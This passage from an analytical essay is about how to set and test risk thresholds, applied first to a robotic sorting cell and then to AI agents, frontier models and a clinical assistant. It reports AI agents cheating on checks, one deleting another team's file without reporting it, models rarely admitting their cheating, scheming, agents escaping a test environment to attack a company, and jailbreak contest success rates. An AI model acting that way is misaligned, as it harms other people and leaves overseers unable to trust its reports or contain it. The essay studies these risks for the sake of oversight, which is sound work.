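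So a staged introduction can't replace the earlier tests. Before anyone works with a new version, the maker should have tested it in the background and capped the possible harm by other means, such as the force limit or padding. The staged trial can then focus on what those tests can't show, mainly how the arm's new movements and the operators affect each other. Operators should be able to decline without losing pay, and the same person should not get every new version first.

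### Revising a threshold or relaxing it

Thresholds have to be revisable, but a maker whose new version has just failed one has a strong incentive to loosen it. Loosening a threshold is justified only if the reason for the change would have supported it equally had the system passed.

Suppose the retrained cell causes 1.3 treated injuries per 100,000 hours, and the maker proposes a limit of 1.5, arguing that a limit of 1 has proved unrealistic. Nobody would have offered that reason if the cell had passed, so this is a relaxation. Now suppose a national survey finds that hand sorting causes 2 injuries per 100,000 hours, not 1.2. That finding would matter whether or not the cell had passed, so it can justify a revision.

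Investigating a failure sometimes reveals a mistake in the threshold. For example, the factory nurse may have counted every plaster as a treated injury. Correcting this passes the test if the maker recounts all injuries in the same way, including those from hand sorting and from versions that passed. Recounting only the failed version's injuries would relax the threshold.

A limit can also be too strict. If the maker had chosen 0.1, and the best cells could reach only 0.5, operators would have to keep sorting by hand at 1.2. The rule allows a revision here because a limit that excludes machines safer than hand sorting was already a mistake before anyone tested the cell. But the maker has to base the new limit on the comparison with hand sorting, not on the 0.5 that the cell achieved.

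A maker can still misuse the rule by looking for good reasons only after a failure. Fixed review dates make this harder, especially if each review must consider evidence for a stricter limit as well as a looser one. Someone who does not profit from the cell should make the decision, if possible without knowing the latest result.

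## Can such thresholds be set for AI assistants and agents?

Much of the method used for the sorting cell also works for software. A coding agent, for example, is a program that uses a language model to write, run and change code for a programmer. Its threshold could allow, per 10,000 tasks, at most one data loss that takes more than a day to restore, with 95% confidence. (Figures without a named source are again illustrative.) Tasks are a better unit than hours because one programmer can run many copies of the agent at once.

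An agent is much easier to test than a robot. The zero-failure rule requires 30,000 tasks without such a loss to support the claim, and a hundred copies of the agent, each finishing ten tasks an hour, would complete them in 30 hours. The tests can use copies of the data, so a failed test harms nobody.

Describing the operating conditions is harder. The cell's conditions fit on one line, but people ask a general-purpose assistant about tax, medicines and broken code, sometimes in the same conversation. A developer could test a random sample of last month's requests, but it would miss the new uses people will find next month. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the software around it.

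The people harmed by AI agents may not be their users. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold based only on harm to the agents' users would not have counted this attack.

Unlike the cell, AI assistants and agents also face attackers, who can keep rewording a request until one version works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public contest in November 2026 in which people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and the rate for the most resistant model was 0.3%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends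 on how many attempts the developer lets people make.

An agent's failure rate can also depend on other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone did cheat in teams once an automated check had accepted one cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found no clear evidence that the agents it tested passed cheating on to each other, but few of those agents posted messages, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such spread. A developer that has tested an agent only on its own should not assume the result applies to a team.

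### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. In an example that Habli and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer might filter its answers, protect it better against theft or delay its release.

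ISO 10218 similarly requires more reliable safety functions for heavier, faster robots. But neither a robot's class nor a model's capability determines how much harm it does. The same model may pose little risk behind strict access controls and a large risk if anyone can download it. A model below every capability threshold could still give thousands of people bad medical advice.

Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test whether a model has reached them. A laboratory can check within days whether a model solves a set of virology problems, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that limits on risk are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly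 on the capability thresholds for decisions. The sorting cell's maker worked in the same order, first setting a limit on injuries and then using it to set a permitted miss rate.

Suppose a developer will accept its model causing at most one cyberattack that shuts down a hospital per 100 years. Each year 20 criminal groups ask the model for help, and its safeguards stop 19 of them. The model may then raise the remaining group's chance of success by at most 1 percentage point. If the safeguards stop only 10 groups, the model may raise each remaining group's chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. The tolerable level of capability therefore depends on both the safeguards and the number of attackers.

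One objection is that the figure of 20 groups is a guess. Criminals adapt, and there are no historical data on the worst attacks, so a precise-looking result could make a release seem better justified than it is. But a company that sets a capability threshold without this calculation also makes assumptions about attackers, and outsiders can't check them. Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk, and having regulators do so would address the worry that companies choose limits that suit them.

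Researchers have since started developing such calculations. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that divides an attack into steps, estimates how each step would go without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much an AI model changes that step. The method has been used to build nine models of cybersecurity risk. Where data are missing, such estimates may still have to come from experts' judgement.

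### What developers have promised

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

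To score well, a framework would have to define that tolerance and pair each capability threshold with a required level of protection. In the hospital example, a model that raises a group's chance of success by 1 percentage point could run only if its safeguards stop 95% of the groups. The company would have to show that each pair keeps the residual risk within its tolerance, and pause development if it can't achieve the required protection. But most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

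The scores are limited because they measure written promises rather than conduct, and because the benchmark is an earlier proposal led by someone who also co-wrote the evaluation. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would still have scored only 54%.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Since a vague promise is hard to break, the fines could encourage companies to promise less.

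In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for abilities that tests missed, later improvements to the model, and people getting around safeguards. Companies' own frameworks often had no such margin. But the code leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, as Article 9 does. It also allows estimates in words such as "moderate", so a developer could comply with a threshold no more precise than a colour on a risk matrix.

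### Marginal risk

Many developers consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models.

A developer can reasonably argue that withholding a new model prevents little harm if criminals can already download a rival's model that gives them the same help. But if two companies each offer a model that is sufficient for an attack, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would not prevent the attack, even though withdrawing both would.

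A moving baseline can also hide an increase in total risk, known as the "boiling frog" effect. If two rivals take turns releasing models, and each model is allowed to be 20% riskier than the rival's latest, the risk can almost triple after six releases. The French rule for trains also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new systems to be at least as safe, so its baseline doesn't drift upwards.

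One solution is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at what attackers could do before general-purpose AI, and to limit the total increase since then. That baseline will become harder to estimate as fewer people work without AI.

### From a cheating rate to a residual risk

Failures that need no attacker are easier to count. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check or reaches a goal by a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also evaluates models privately for AI labs (Gray Swan, 2026).

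Like the risk score of 0.25, a cheating rate can't decide whether an agent is safe enough to use. It has to become a rate of harm:

serious losses per year = chances to cheat per year × share of chances taken × share of cheats that nobody catches in time × share of those that cause a serious loss

Suppose an agent has five chances to cheat on each of 250 working days, people miss 40% of its cheats, and 1 in 100 missed cheats causes a serious loss. Only the cheating rates in the table are measured.

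| Model | Cheating rate | Cheats per year | Missed by people | Serious losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 10 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 51 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 785 | 314 | 3.1 |

With a threshold of one serious loss in ten years, or 0.1 a year, only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass. If it had 20 chances a day instead of five, its result would be 0.16 and it would fail. Sampling error can also make a result inconclusive. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. That is 0.06 to 0.39 losses a year, a range that includes the threshold, so the test results don't establish whether this model passes.

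**Exposure.** Agents meet chances to cheat "many times a day", according to a Gray Swan report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The calculation needs an actual count, which a company could take from its agents' logs. The chances must also resemble those in the test, because cheating rates vary widely between tests. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3, an older OpenAI model, cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

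**The chance that a person notices.** In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. A user who saw only the free space would have been satisfied. Asking the agent isn't a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in British government tests, models that had cheated called it wrong less than half the time. People may also check less when an agent rarely cheats. If nobody checked GPT-6.2 Astra's work, its result would rise from 0.04 to 0.1.

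Researchers can miss cheating as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST likewise warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not how often any model cheats.

**Severity.** Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Putting the 3.4% straight into the formula would be a mistake because nobody has verified the reports, people are probably more likely to report bad incidents, and only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking. The reports also describe misbehaviour that someone noticed, whereas the formula's severity term covers cheats that nobody caught in time.

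The severity may also change with the next model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat.

Gray Swan recommends a rate "very close to 0%". That is a sensible performance target, but a company can often reduce the risk sooner by limiting the damage an agent can do. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files can't destroy them, however often it cheats, unless it finds a way around the restriction.

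### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Some researchers want developers to argue in a safety case that the probability of a catastrophe while a model is in use is below an acceptable level. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most existing work of this kind for concentrating on the decision to release a model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights end without a crash. A safety case should therefore also cover training data, training methods and what happens after release.

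Feakins and colleagues also want developers to document what they have done about each residual risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported reducing scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may be part of the residual risk the developer accepts.

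But 1% is a rate of behaviour in tests. As with cheating, the remaining risk also depends on how often the model has a chance to scheme, whether anyone would notice, and what harm would follow. The developer is also a poor choice to accept this risk alone, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no part in the decision. Feakins and colleagues do write elsewhere in the paper that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate.

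They acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe could appear infinite, which would make even a tiny probability unacceptable. They propose the ALARP test to address this, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability. The top claim in their example, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", doesn't include a probability.

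Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI assistants and agents. The method comes from mature systems with well-understood hazards, and a case that leaves out unknown hazards can create false confidence. Developers' frameworks also tend to judge risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, without a rule for combining them into an overall residual risk.

### A threshold for a clinical assistant

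Setting a threshold is much more feasible for an assistant with one task in one setting. Habli and colleagues discuss an AI system that helps treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. One hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

Suppose a hospital limits serious harm from this error to 2 cases per 100,000 patient-days. The system makes 12 recommendations per patient each day, doctors follow one dangerous recommendation in five, and one in 20 of those causes serious harm. Then:

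tolerable share of dangerous recommendations = 0.00002 ÷ (12 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.00017, or one in 6,000

Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 18,000 recommendations without a dangerous one. A unit with 20 beds produces that many in 75 days, and the system can run in the background while doctors treat patients as usual. But recommendations for the same patient are not independent, so in the worst case the hospital would need 18,000 patients. That would take this unit about 12 years if each patient stayed five days. Fifteen such units could do it in ten months, and using stored records might be faster still.

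This error is also easy to recognise, because the patient's blood pressure is in the record. A simple program with no learned parts can therefore count dangerous recommendations during the test and block them once the system is in use. It would act like a light curtain, but without interrupting anyone's work.

Wrong doses for patients with low blood pressure are harder to count, because doctors may disagree about the right dose and the record doesn't show what would have happened with a different one. For this hazard, the hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the assistant, ideally in a randomised trial. The results would also help to justify the threshold, since existing care is the obvious alternative to using the assistant.

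The assistant could run on a general-purpose model if the hospital tests the finished system and controls its updates. But the threshold would apply only in that unit. If a relative at home types the same patient's readings into a public chatbot, no doctor reviews the answer and the hospital has no record of the question.
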